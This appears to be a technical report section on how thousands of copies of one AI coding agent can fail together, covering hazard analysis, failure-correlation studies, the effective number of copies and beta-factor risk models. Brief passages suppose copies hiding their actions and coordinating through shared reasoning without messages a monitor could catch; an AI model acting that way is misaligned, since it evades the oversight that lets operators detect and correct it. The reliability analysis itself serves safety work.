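The company can then treat each row as AERoS treats a blocked route. For the stuck copy, a group requirement could be that fewer than 1% of claimed tasks go 30 minutes without new code, even when a tenth of the copies have lost contact with the test server. Each copy would have to give up a task after 20 minutes without progress. Since a stuck copy may not follow this rule, the task database should enforce it. The company also needs to apply the guide words to the new rule. For example, if the test server goes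 down for 20 minutes, the database could release every task at once.

No procedure of this kind can show that the list of hazards is complete. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes completeness as a common worry in hazard analysis. Guide words reduce that worry but don't remove it. HAZOP has no systematic way to adapt its guide words to a new field, so the result depends on who does the analysis. The five guide words here have no record of use in industry. Using too many would also be a problem, because the number of combinations grows quickly and most are trivial.

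A company might ask a language model to suggest hazards. That would add ideas, but if the company used the same model as the copies under analysis, the suggestions could have the same blind spots. The tool also needs checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies systems-theoretic process analysis to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model, and lists hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a misleading system description that steers the results.

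### What the Gradient Institute's failure modes add

A different approach starts from known ways that groups of AI agents go wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report, describes six of these for agents that one organisation controls. Its examples are invented but specific enough to compare with the guide words.

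| Failure mode | Example | Would the guide words find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others order materials and book lorries to match | Probably not, because only one agent makes the original mistake |
| Communication failure | One agent calls a power substation "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and another tells the public that power is back | Probably not, because the problem is the meaning of a word |
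| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same new scheme | Yes, under "all at once" |
| Conformity bias | Planning agents fall in behind one that favours social media campaigns | Partly: "all at once" covers the bad agreement but doesn't explain it |
| Deficient theory of mind (failing to allow for what other agents know or will do) | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices and ends the surge | Yes, under "in conflict" |
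| Mixed motives | One agent splits its orders to stay below a spending limit that another agent introduced | Yes, under "in conflict" |

Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can look the same from outside because both end with every agent giving the same wrong answer. Monoculture collapse comes from the shared model and needs only a shared trigger. In conformity bias, agents influence each other directly. One agent states a mistake confidently, others agree, and each agreement puts more pressure on the rest.

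An investigator can distinguish monoculture collapse from conformity bias by rerunning an agent without the others' messages, as with the routes to joint action. To test for monoculture collapse, Reid and colleagues suggest giving all five fraud detectors the same unfamiliar frauds and comparing their responses. For conformity bias, they suggest showing an agent invented answers attributed to its peers and recording how often it abandons a correct position. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because copies that review code separately and vote in secret can't talk each other into a mistake but can still all miss the same fault.

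The guide words are better than Reid and colleagues' list for finding hazards among copies that never communicate. The list puts competition for resources under mixed motives, but 5,000 copies with the same aim can still overload a test server. It also has no obvious place for a login service that fails because well-behaved copies all renew their keys on the hour. The list is most useful for finding failures that depend on what messages mean, so the company should go through it wherever one copy reads another's output.

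Neither method handles deliberate misbehaviour well. Reid and colleagues focus on unreliable agents and leave deception largely to other work. The guide words describe harmful outcomes whatever the motive, but an early sign such as a repeated delete command is less dependable if copies try to hide what they are doing.

### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

Winfield and Nembrini distinguish random errors, such as a worn-out motor, from systematic errors in the design, and they analyze only the random ones. They say the swarm has no common point of failure because it has no central controller. Their estimate of which faults are serious assumes that only a few robots, conservatively under 5%, fail at once. But the robots all run the same program, so a bug in it could affect all of them. Leaving out systematic errors is a much more serious problem for copies of a model, because weights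 don't wear out and most faults in the model itself are systematic.

Robots also differ from each other more than copies do. Hunt (2026), in *Temperament Engineering*, notes that no two robots are identical, because their batteries, sensors and motors vary. Hunt proposes that designers use such differences deliberately, because a swarm whose members all follow one strategy can be brittle when conditions change. A designer might, for example, combine a cautious majority with a few bold robots. Hunt suggests that instructions could set the temperament of robots controlled by a language model. The coding company could try the same with its copies, but they would all still have the same weights, and different instructions may not remove a fault in those weights.

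The lack of variation undermines a common way to detect faults. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017), 20 simulated robots observed their neighbours and voted on which ones were behaving abnormally. This relies on a faulty robot behaving differently from most of the others. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) points out that methods which learn what is normal from the swarm itself cannot easily detect a fault in most of the robots. If 4,900 of the 5,000 coding agents began misreading dates, the 100 that read them correctly would look faulty. The company therefore needs something outside the population to compare the agents with, such as tasks with known answers.

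The swarm robots are also simple enough to analyse fairly completely. Winfield and Nembrini's robot has three layers of behaviour: move forward, avoid obstacles and stay with the swarm. A coding agent can write a new program in the middle of a task, so nobody can list everything it might do. It can also reason about the other copies. This might help it notice that another copy is stuck, which a simple robot has trouble doing. But because the copies share weights, each might also predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place. They could then coordinate without sending any messages that a monitor could catch.

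Distance limits how fast trouble spreads in a swarm, because a stuck robot directly holds back only the robots near it, which then hold back others. But one message on a shared channel can reach all 5,000 coding agents within seconds. The operator can use the same channel to pause them. And an analyst of copies can't start by assuming, as Winfield and Nembrini did, that only a few members have the fault. Anchoring remains a hazard without that assumption, because it requires only that some members wait for one that has stopped making progress. For every other row in the table, the company also needs to estimate how many copies would fail together.

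## Measuring how often copies fail together

The usual measure is failure correlation, the degree to which copies fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. It is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when copies always fail together. Software engineers studied joint failure long before language models existed, because they hoped that programs written by different people could compensate for one another's bugs.

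### Programs written separately still failed together

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification. A computer runs all of them on each input and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the programs failing independently, so that two of them rarely fail on the same input.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program that had already been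 through several million tests.

Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. To test for independence, Knight and Leveson worked out how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that none fails is

P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

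and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = the sum of P₀ × *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) over all 27 programs

The chance that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fail and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails. If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would predict about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once. That total is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so they rejected independence.

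Different programmers had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Other programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. If the same is true of language models, a developer who keeps testing and correcting a model may be left mostly with failures that its copies share.

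Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small application, and that N-version programming could still be useful even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of inaccuracy.

### The same experiment with coding agents

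*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It kept the specification, the 200-test entry requirement and the million random inputs. Each of 23 models, running in one of five agent systems, attempted the program once in each of three programming languages. Of these 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests.

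If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected, but there were 429. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

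Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. These averages slightly overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better ones could usually outvote it. The 5,452 groups that failed got about 416 inputs wrong on average, almost the same as the 419 inputs on which programs written in each of the three languages failed together, so voting removed the lone failures but left the shared ones.

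### Programs from one model gained least from voting

Ron and colleagues collected only one program from each combination, so they couldn't measure how alike several programs from one model are. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured this in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming-contest problems to 12 models, using five languages and three styles of prompt, and took five programs from each combination. They discarded any program that failed one of three basic tests.

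For each pair of remaining programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If there are *T* tests and the two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of them, chance predicts *F*₁*F*₂/*T* shared failures. With *O* for the observed number, their statistic is

Z = (*O* − *F*₁*F*₂/*T*) / √[*F*₁*F*₂(*T* − *F*₁)(*T* − *F*₂) / (*T*²(*T* − 1))]

If two programs each fail two tests out of ten, we would expect 0.4 shared failures by chance. If they fail the same two tests, the overlap is three standard deviations above chance, so Z is 3. The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Pairs from the same model scored higher than pairs from different models, by 0.36 on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases.

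The rise in Z from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases probably overstates the increase in correlation. Z equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests but about 21 edge cases. That difference could explain most of the rise. It doesn't fully explain why the gap between same-model and different-model pairs doubled, so copies of one model may be especially alike on unusual inputs.

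Nogueira and colleagues also measured redundancy effectiveness, the share of the ideal gain from voting that a group achieves:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of one program)

Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to about 0.95. The effectiveness of voting, meaning the share of that expected gain it achieved, was 0.44 for five programs and 0.43 for three. When all the programs came from one model, it was only 0.24 for five and 0.27 for three.

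They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most had the same underlying flaw. A count of shared test failures can therefore miss shared faults. The problems were short and precisely specified, and the 12 models didn't include the largest ones available, so the exact figures may not hold for today's coding agents.

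### The effective number of copies

The effective number of copies is the number of independent copies that would give as much protection or information as the correlated ones do. Imagine that *N* copies answer the same question and somebody averages their answers. Each copy's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors is *N* variances plus *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² each. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

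σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*

With *M* independent copies, the variance would be σ²/*M*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

*M* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0, the effective number is *N*, and if *r* is 1, it is 1. The formula equals 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*). Since (1 − *r*)/*N* is never negative, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however many copies the operator adds.

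| Failure correlation *r* | 10 copies | 100 copies | 5,000 copies | Ceiling (1/*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect with ten copies, makes 5,000 copies worth fewer than 100.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to simulated markets in which agents bet on the answers to questions. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, chose between a true answer and a false one, often a common misconception. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

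Most of the agreement between the agents seems to come from their shared weights. Each agent saw the market price before betting, so they could have influenced one another. But when Begin and colleagues ran copies of four different models separately, the average correlation between copies of the same model was still 0.68, ranging from 0.59 to 0.83.

They also varied the size of the market from 5 to 40 agents. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, close to the ceiling of 1/0.68. They calculated it from the same formula, so this mainly confirms that the correlation doesn't fall as the market grows. The accuracy figures are better evidence. Markets of every size got between 66% and 70% of the questions right, and an agent working alone got 70%.

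Preference optimisation, a training stage that makes a model favour the kinds of answers people prefer, can raise the correlation. In Tulu 3, a family of models with public checkpoints from each stage, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. A developer therefore can't assume that a figure measured on one version of a model will hold for the next.

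Numerical estimates can be even more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough estimates of quantities, repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 0.91. At that correlation, any number of repeats is worth at most 1.1 independent answers.

The formula applies to test evidence as well as to voting. In the coding company example, the limit of 8 serious failures per million tasks relied on 375,000 independent test tasks with no serious failures. If testers instead ran 37,500 different tasks ten times each, and runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.68, they would have the equivalent of about 53,000 independent tests. Finding no serious failures would then support a limit of only about 57 per million.

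### Why the correlation between pairs is not enough

The effective number describes how well averaging across copies works, and it assumes that every pair of copies is equally correlated. It doesn't give the chance that many copies fail at once, because groups with the same correlation between pairs can differ in how often all their copies fail together.

Three copies can all fail together more often than independent copies would, even when no pair is correlated. Suppose each copy fails half the time. If all three are fully independent, they fail together one time in eight. Suppose instead that either all three fail or exactly one does, and that the four possibilities (all three, only the first, only the second, only the third) are equally likely. Each copy still fails half the time, and each pair still fails together a quarter of the time, as independent copies would, but all three fail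 together one time in four.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that models all failed together more often than the correlations between pairs predicted. All 67 models in the sample gave a wrong answer on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3.0% to 8.1%, but even the lower end is above the prediction. The gap between the observed and predicted rates was negligible for two models and grew as Chen added more.

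Copies of one model should be more alike than Chen's models, which came from 21 providers. In a separate test, repeated answers from one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for different models of similar quality. The coding company should therefore count directly how often more than 50 copies fail on the same input.

### Copies also make the same choices

Copies can also agree on choices that aren't mistakes, like the assistants that all schedule jobs for midnight. In one of several examples from Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents running one model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A pair picked at random from the 30 therefore had at least a 35% chance of sharing a name, although the agents could have chosen almost anything.

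In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When each agent in a group could build anything impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects had similar failures. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best as a group if they all cooperate, the agents settled on one strategy and then all stopped cooperating at the same time. They could communicate, so they may have influenced one another.

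These are anecdotes, and Anthropic didn't give the same tasks to groups of people for comparison. They still matter for the coding company because tests that mark each answer right or wrong would miss such problems. A reasonable branch name becomes a problem only when several agents use it in the same repository. The company should record what copies choose, such as file names, libraries and scheduled job times, and calculate how often two copies make the same choice.

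### How much of the correlation comes from hard questions

Copies may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and models fail 2% of them, while the other half are hard and models fail 50% of them. Even if two models fail independently on each question, their failures will have a correlation of about 0.3 across the whole test, because both fail mostly on the hard half.

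Accounting for differences between questions has weakened some well-known findings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) found a median agreement between models of 0.498, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After Zinner adjusted for estimates of how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones, the median correlation between the remaining errors was −0.018, practically zero. In a later test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small correlation of 0.068 remained.

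Zinner compared different models, and adjusting for question difficulty is much less informative for copies of one model. When the data include only similar models, a question they all get wrong because of a shared weakness looks like a hard question. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) also found that the adjustment removed most of the correlation between models and sometimes reversed it. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost disappeared, and it came back as they added models from other developers.

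The problem is worst with copies of one model. If engineers estimate difficulty from the copies' own results, "hard" means "hard for this model", so adjusting for difficulty hides the shared failures they are looking for. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough model of difficulty can explain away any pattern of joint failure.

Adjusting the figures can help find the cause of a joint failure, but it doesn't make the failure less harmful. If a hard database migration makes 200 copies delete data in the same hour, the company has lost the data whether or not other models would have made the same mistake. The company should use the unadjusted figures to judge whether it meets its limit of 50 failures an hour. It can use the adjusted figures to help choose a remedy. Switching to a different model might prevent failures caused by a fault that only this model has, but probably not failures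 on tasks that are hard for every model.

### When copies fail in different ways

Another reason to expect less correlation is that a model's failures can vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this in research connected to Anthropic. They had models answer the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

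Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but at least as inconsistent on the hardest ones.

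Averaging *N* attempts leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by *N*, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with groups of up to 32 attempts. If *s* is the share of the error due to bias, averaging reduces the total error by a factor of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*s*). This is the earlier formula for the effective number of copies, with *s* in place of *r*. If longer tasks lower *s*, a group of copies working on long tasks is worth more independent copies than a test with short questions would suggest.

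But varied failures can still happen at the same time. The coding company's limit is 50 failures in an hour among 5,000 copies, or 1%. If a confusing instruction reaches every copy and gives each a 5% chance of a serious failure, about 250 will fail. Those copies may delete different files for different reasons, and a copy that tries again may well succeed, but the engineers will have 250 failures to undo.

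Differences in context should also make copies fail together less often. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds. The experimental evidence is mixed. When Begin and colleagues gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy, but the effective number of agents rose only from 1.6 to 2.1. More random sampling also lowered the correlation, but the settings that lowered it most made the agents less accurate. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the style of the prompt had almost no effect. None of these experiments tested copies partway through different long jobs, as most copies in the coding company are.

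### A procedure for measuring joint failure

The coding company can start with two sets of inputs. The first is a random sample of real tasks, used to measure how often copies make ordinary errors. The second should contain possible shared triggers, such as new standing instructions, a tool update or a change of date. The hazard analysis is the best source for these triggers.

The tasks should be open-ended, like the company's real work. Chen asked models 79 science questions in two formats. Every model got the same ten questions wrong when there were no answer choices, but with multiple-choice answers, at least one model got each question right. Engineers should also check the expected answers, because an error in the answer key makes all the copies look wrong together. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly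 wrong, although removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%.

Each input then has to go to many copies with realistic contexts, such as saved sessions from different repositories. For ordinary tasks, 30 contexts per input is a reasonable start, since Hägele and colleagues got stable estimates from 30 attempts. Inputs that could reach every copy need more. If an input makes 1% of copies fail seriously, there is a 74% chance of seeing no failure in 30 runs, but only a 5% chance in 300. The engineers should also repeat some runs with an identical context to measure how much of the variation comes from context and how much from random sampling.

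To calculate the correlation, the engineers need the overall failure rate *p* and the rate *q* at which two randomly chosen runs of the same input both fail. If *k* of *n* runs fail on an input, the share of pairs in which both fail is *k*(*k* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)), and *q* is the average of this over all inputs. Then

*r* = (*q* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the engineers give each of 1,000 inputs to 30 copies, each in a different context. On 990 inputs no copy fails, and on each of the other ten, 15 copies fail. Then *p* is 0.005, *q* is about 0.0024 and *r* is about 0.48. The engineers should also report that ten of the 1,000 inputs made half the copies fail. The correlation applies only to copies that receive the same input, so the company also needs to record how often copies receive the same input in practice.

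To adjust for difficulty, the engineers can run the same inputs on several models from other developers and use the results to estimate how hard each input is. They should try more than one reasonable baseline, as Jo and colleagues advise, and check whether the conclusion changes. The safety case should give the figures before and after adjustment.

The company has to measure severe failures separately, because frequent minor errors can hide them. Suppose each copy makes a minor mistake on 2% of tasks, independently of the others, and one input in 100,000 makes every copy fail severely. The correlation between copies would be 1 for severe failures but only about 0.0005 for all failures together, which looks harmless. There is also some evidence that severe and minor failures behave differently. In Zinner's experiments, a severe conflict in the instructions given to all the models made joint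 failure about four times as common, while milder shared errors mostly had no clear effect.

Severe failures are too rare for random sampling to produce many. But when a copy does fail severely, in a test or in real use, engineers can replay its input in a sandbox with 300 other contexts and count how many copies fail. If one copy has failed, the chance that another fails on the same input is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). When *p* is tiny, this is almost equal to *r*, so the replays directly measure the correlation of severe failures. They also help estimate the beta factor.

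If the company has seen no severe failures, it has none to replay and can only set an upper bound on how often copies fail together. Suppose it tests 1,000 inputs of the kind that reach every copy, each in 300 contexts, and no copy fails severely. It can then be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 such inputs would make 1% or more of its copies fail. If one new shared input arrives each day, the chance of getting such a harmful input within 90 days could still be as high as about one in four, far above the company's limit of 1 in 2,000 for failures from shared triggers.

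## Calculating the risk of a shared failure: models from redundant systems

The coding company can't test enough shared inputs to show that it meets its limit of 1 in 2,000 for shared triggers. Engineers who build redundant systems have a similar problem. They seldom see all the parts fail at once, so they calculate the risk from things they can observe more easily. The simplest calculation multiplies the parts' failure probabilities, but it is right only if the parts fail independently.

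### How Ariane 5 lost both of its guidance units

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The main computer would switch to the backup if the active unit failed. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, the backup stopped 36.7 seconds into the flight sequence. The active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

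The units had identical hardware and software. The software converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit number, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had written this code for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gains horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number became too large. Each unit responded to the error by shutting down its processor, as its specification required. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had never happened, and the rocket broke up.

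Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since a healthy backup can take over. The Inquiry Board found that the development of Ariane 5 was biased throughout towards guarding against such faults. But neither unit was broken, and the shutdown rule switched off both. Given that the first unit had failed, the chance that the second would fail was practically 1, so multiplying two small failure probabilities would have been meaningless.

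The software had never failed in this way on Ariane 4, because that rocket's flight path kept the number small. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed the values had physical limits or a large safety margin. Nobody tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, and the simulations of the whole system replaced them with stand-in software. When investigators ran the real software with the real flight path, it failed in the same way. The coding company would repeat this mistake if it treated a million safe tasks under its old standing instructions as evidence about new instructions.

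### The beta factor

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components at about the same time because of one shared cause. The usual way to include such failures in a calculation is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from causes striking all like components together. Suppose a component fails with probability *p* in some period. The model splits *p* into two parts:

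- (1 − β)*p*, from causes that strike this component alone
- β*p*, from causes that strike every like component at once

A group of *n* components fails completely if the common cause occurs or if all *n* happen to fail separately. When both are unlikely, the chance is about

((1 − β)*p*)^*n* + β*p*

If two units each fail on one flight in 1,000 and β is 5%, the first term is about 0.9 in a million and the second is 50 in a million, so both units fail on about 51 flights in a million. Multiplying the two failure rates would have given one in a million. A third unit reduces the figure only to about 50 in a million, and adding more units cannot bring it below β*p*.

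### How industry chooses a value

Engineers rarely have enough records to calculate β for their own equipment, so they often estimate it with a checklist. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) describes the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It has about 40 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as physical separation, differences in design, staff training and temperature control. The answers add up to a score, which a table converts into a β of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that process signals, or 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. The British nuclear industry uses a similar scoring method. Nuclear organisations in nine countries also collect records of common-cause failures through a shared project that began in 1994.

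Hauge and colleagues checked the usual values against about 12,000 maintenance records from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. An industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7% for the main types of safety equipment, but the records suggested 11% to 20%. Earlier calculations had therefore probably been too optimistic. The facilities differed greatly, and some had no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment.

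Even with good records, the estimate of β depends on how engineers count failures. Among 346 level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is, 54 had developed dangerous faults that no automatic check had detected. Three common-cause events accounted for 13 of these faults, affecting nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a β of 24%. Counting each event as a pair of failures gives 6 out of 47, or 13%. A third formula gives 18% if the transmitters are assumed to belong to groups of nine, but 7% if the groups are assumed to have 20.

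The checklist would be a poor guide for copies of a model. They have no physical wear, and they would score badly on differences in design. The third formula comes from a definition that is easier to apply: given that one component has failed, β is the chance that another particular component fails at the same time. For model copies, this is approximately

β = *s* × *r*

Here *s* is the share of serious failures that happen on inputs reaching the whole population within the same hour, which the company can calculate from its logs. *r* is the chance that another copy also fails on such an input, which the company measures with its replays. If 10% of serious failures happen on shared inputs, and half of the other copies fail when they receive the same input, β is 5%.

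### Why different programs still fail together

Programs written by separate teams failed together in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Eckhardt and Lee gave a general reason for this in 1985. As Ron and colleagues summarise it, parts of a specification can be unclear, and programmers with similar training tend to misread them in the same way. Some inputs are therefore harder than others for every team.

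Let *d*(*x*) be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input *x*. Two teams work separately, so the chance that both programs fail on *x* is *d*(*x*)². The average of *d* over all inputs is the ordinary failure rate *p*. The chance that both programs fail on a random input is the average of *d*², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

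chance that both fail = *p*² + Var(*d*)

Unless every input is equally hard, the variance in difficulty is positive and the programs fail together more often than independent ones would. Suppose programs never fail on 99% of inputs and fail 10% of the time on the remaining 1%. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on one in 10,000.

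For copies of one model, *d*(*x*) is the chance that a copy fails on *x*, averaged over the contexts it might have. Dividing Var(*d*) by *p*(1 − *p*) gives the failure correlation *r* from the company's measurements. If the model gives the same wrong answer to *x* in nearly every context, *d*(*x*) is close to 1. If *d*(*x*) is always either 0 or 1, the variance reaches its maximum of *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance that two copies both fail is *p*.

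Littlewood and Miller extended this argument in 1989 to programs that teams develop using deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the formula becomes

chance that both fail = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(*d*_A, *d*_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

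The coding company could use this result to choose how to check its agents' changes. Suppose a copy makes a serious mistake on 10% of the hardest 1% of tasks, and a reviewer misses mistakes at the same rate on its own hardest 1%. If the hard tasks are the same for both, a mistake gets through on one task in 10,000. If the hard tasks are unrelated, the figure is one in a million, and if they don't overlap at all, it is zero. A reviewer model from another developer may still share many of the copy's faults, as different models did in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. A database rule that blocks any command to delete a live table is a more promising second method because it doesn't have to interpret the task.

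### A year with 5,000 copies

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the company's 5,000 copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in any hour. The copies then average 0.5 failures an hour, or 12 a day, slightly more than the ten a day the company's claim allows. Suppose also that β is 5%.

Separate causes make each copy fail with probability 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which adds up to 0.475 failures an hour across the population. The common cause occurs with probability 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 in a million, per hour. When it does, all 5,000 copies fail, which adds 0.025 failures an hour on average. The total is still 0.5. But a year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of at least one population-wide failure in a year is

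1 − (1 − 0.000005)^8760 ≈ 4.3%

If the copies failed independently, the chance of even 51 failures in the same hour at some point in the year would be about 1 in 10⁷⁸.

| Beta factor | Average time between population-wide failures | Chance in 90 days | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,140 years | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 228 years | 0.11% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 114 years | 0.22% | 0.87% |
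| 5% | 23 years | 1.1% | 4.3% |
| 15% | 7.6 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 10% | 35% |

The company's limit is 1 in 1,000 over 90 days. Meeting it at this failure rate would require a β below about 0.46%, which is lower than the lowest value the IEC 61508 checklist can produce for any equipment. Such a figure would be hard to defend for copies with identical weights.

The calculation does not include the number of copies, so a population of 50 would have the same 4.3% chance of failing completely, although the failure would do less damage.

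β can rise or fall while the risk of a shared failure stays the same, because it also depends on the rate of separate failures. If the company halves that rate by fixing ordinary bugs, β rises from 5% to about 9.5%, but the chance of a population-wide failure stays at 4.3%. The company should therefore report the common-cause rate, β*p*, alongside β.

Converting β into a number of events also makes it easier to judge. If weekly updates were the only common cause, a β of 5% would mean that about one update in 1,200 makes every copy fail. Engineers who have worked with software updates may find that hard to believe. If one update in 100 made every copy fail, the chance of a population-wide failure in a year would be about 41%.

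### When a cause strikes only some copies

In the beta-factor model, either one component fails or all of them do. Hauge and colleagues point out that real events often fall in between, such as the three that affected nine, two and two transmitters. Copies of a model also have different contexts, so a bad instruction may affect only the copies working on databases.

The share of copies that fail in each common-cause event matters a great deal for the company's limit of 50 failures an hour. Suppose common causes still account for 5% of each copy's failures, but each event makes only a tenth of the copies fail. To produce the same number of failures, these events must happen ten times as often as events that make every copy fail.

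| Share of copies each event strikes | Failures per event | Average time between events | Chance in a year of more than 50 failures in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 23 years | 4% |
| 10% | about 500 | 2.3 years | 35% |
| 2% | about 100 | 5.5 months | 89% |
| 0.5% | about 25 | 6 weeks | about 0.2%, nearly all from two events in the same hour |

All four rows have the same average failure rate and the same share of common-cause failures. An engineer who assumed that every event affects the whole population would report a risk of 4% when the true figure could be 89%. The company therefore needs to know both how often common causes occur and how many copies they usually affect.

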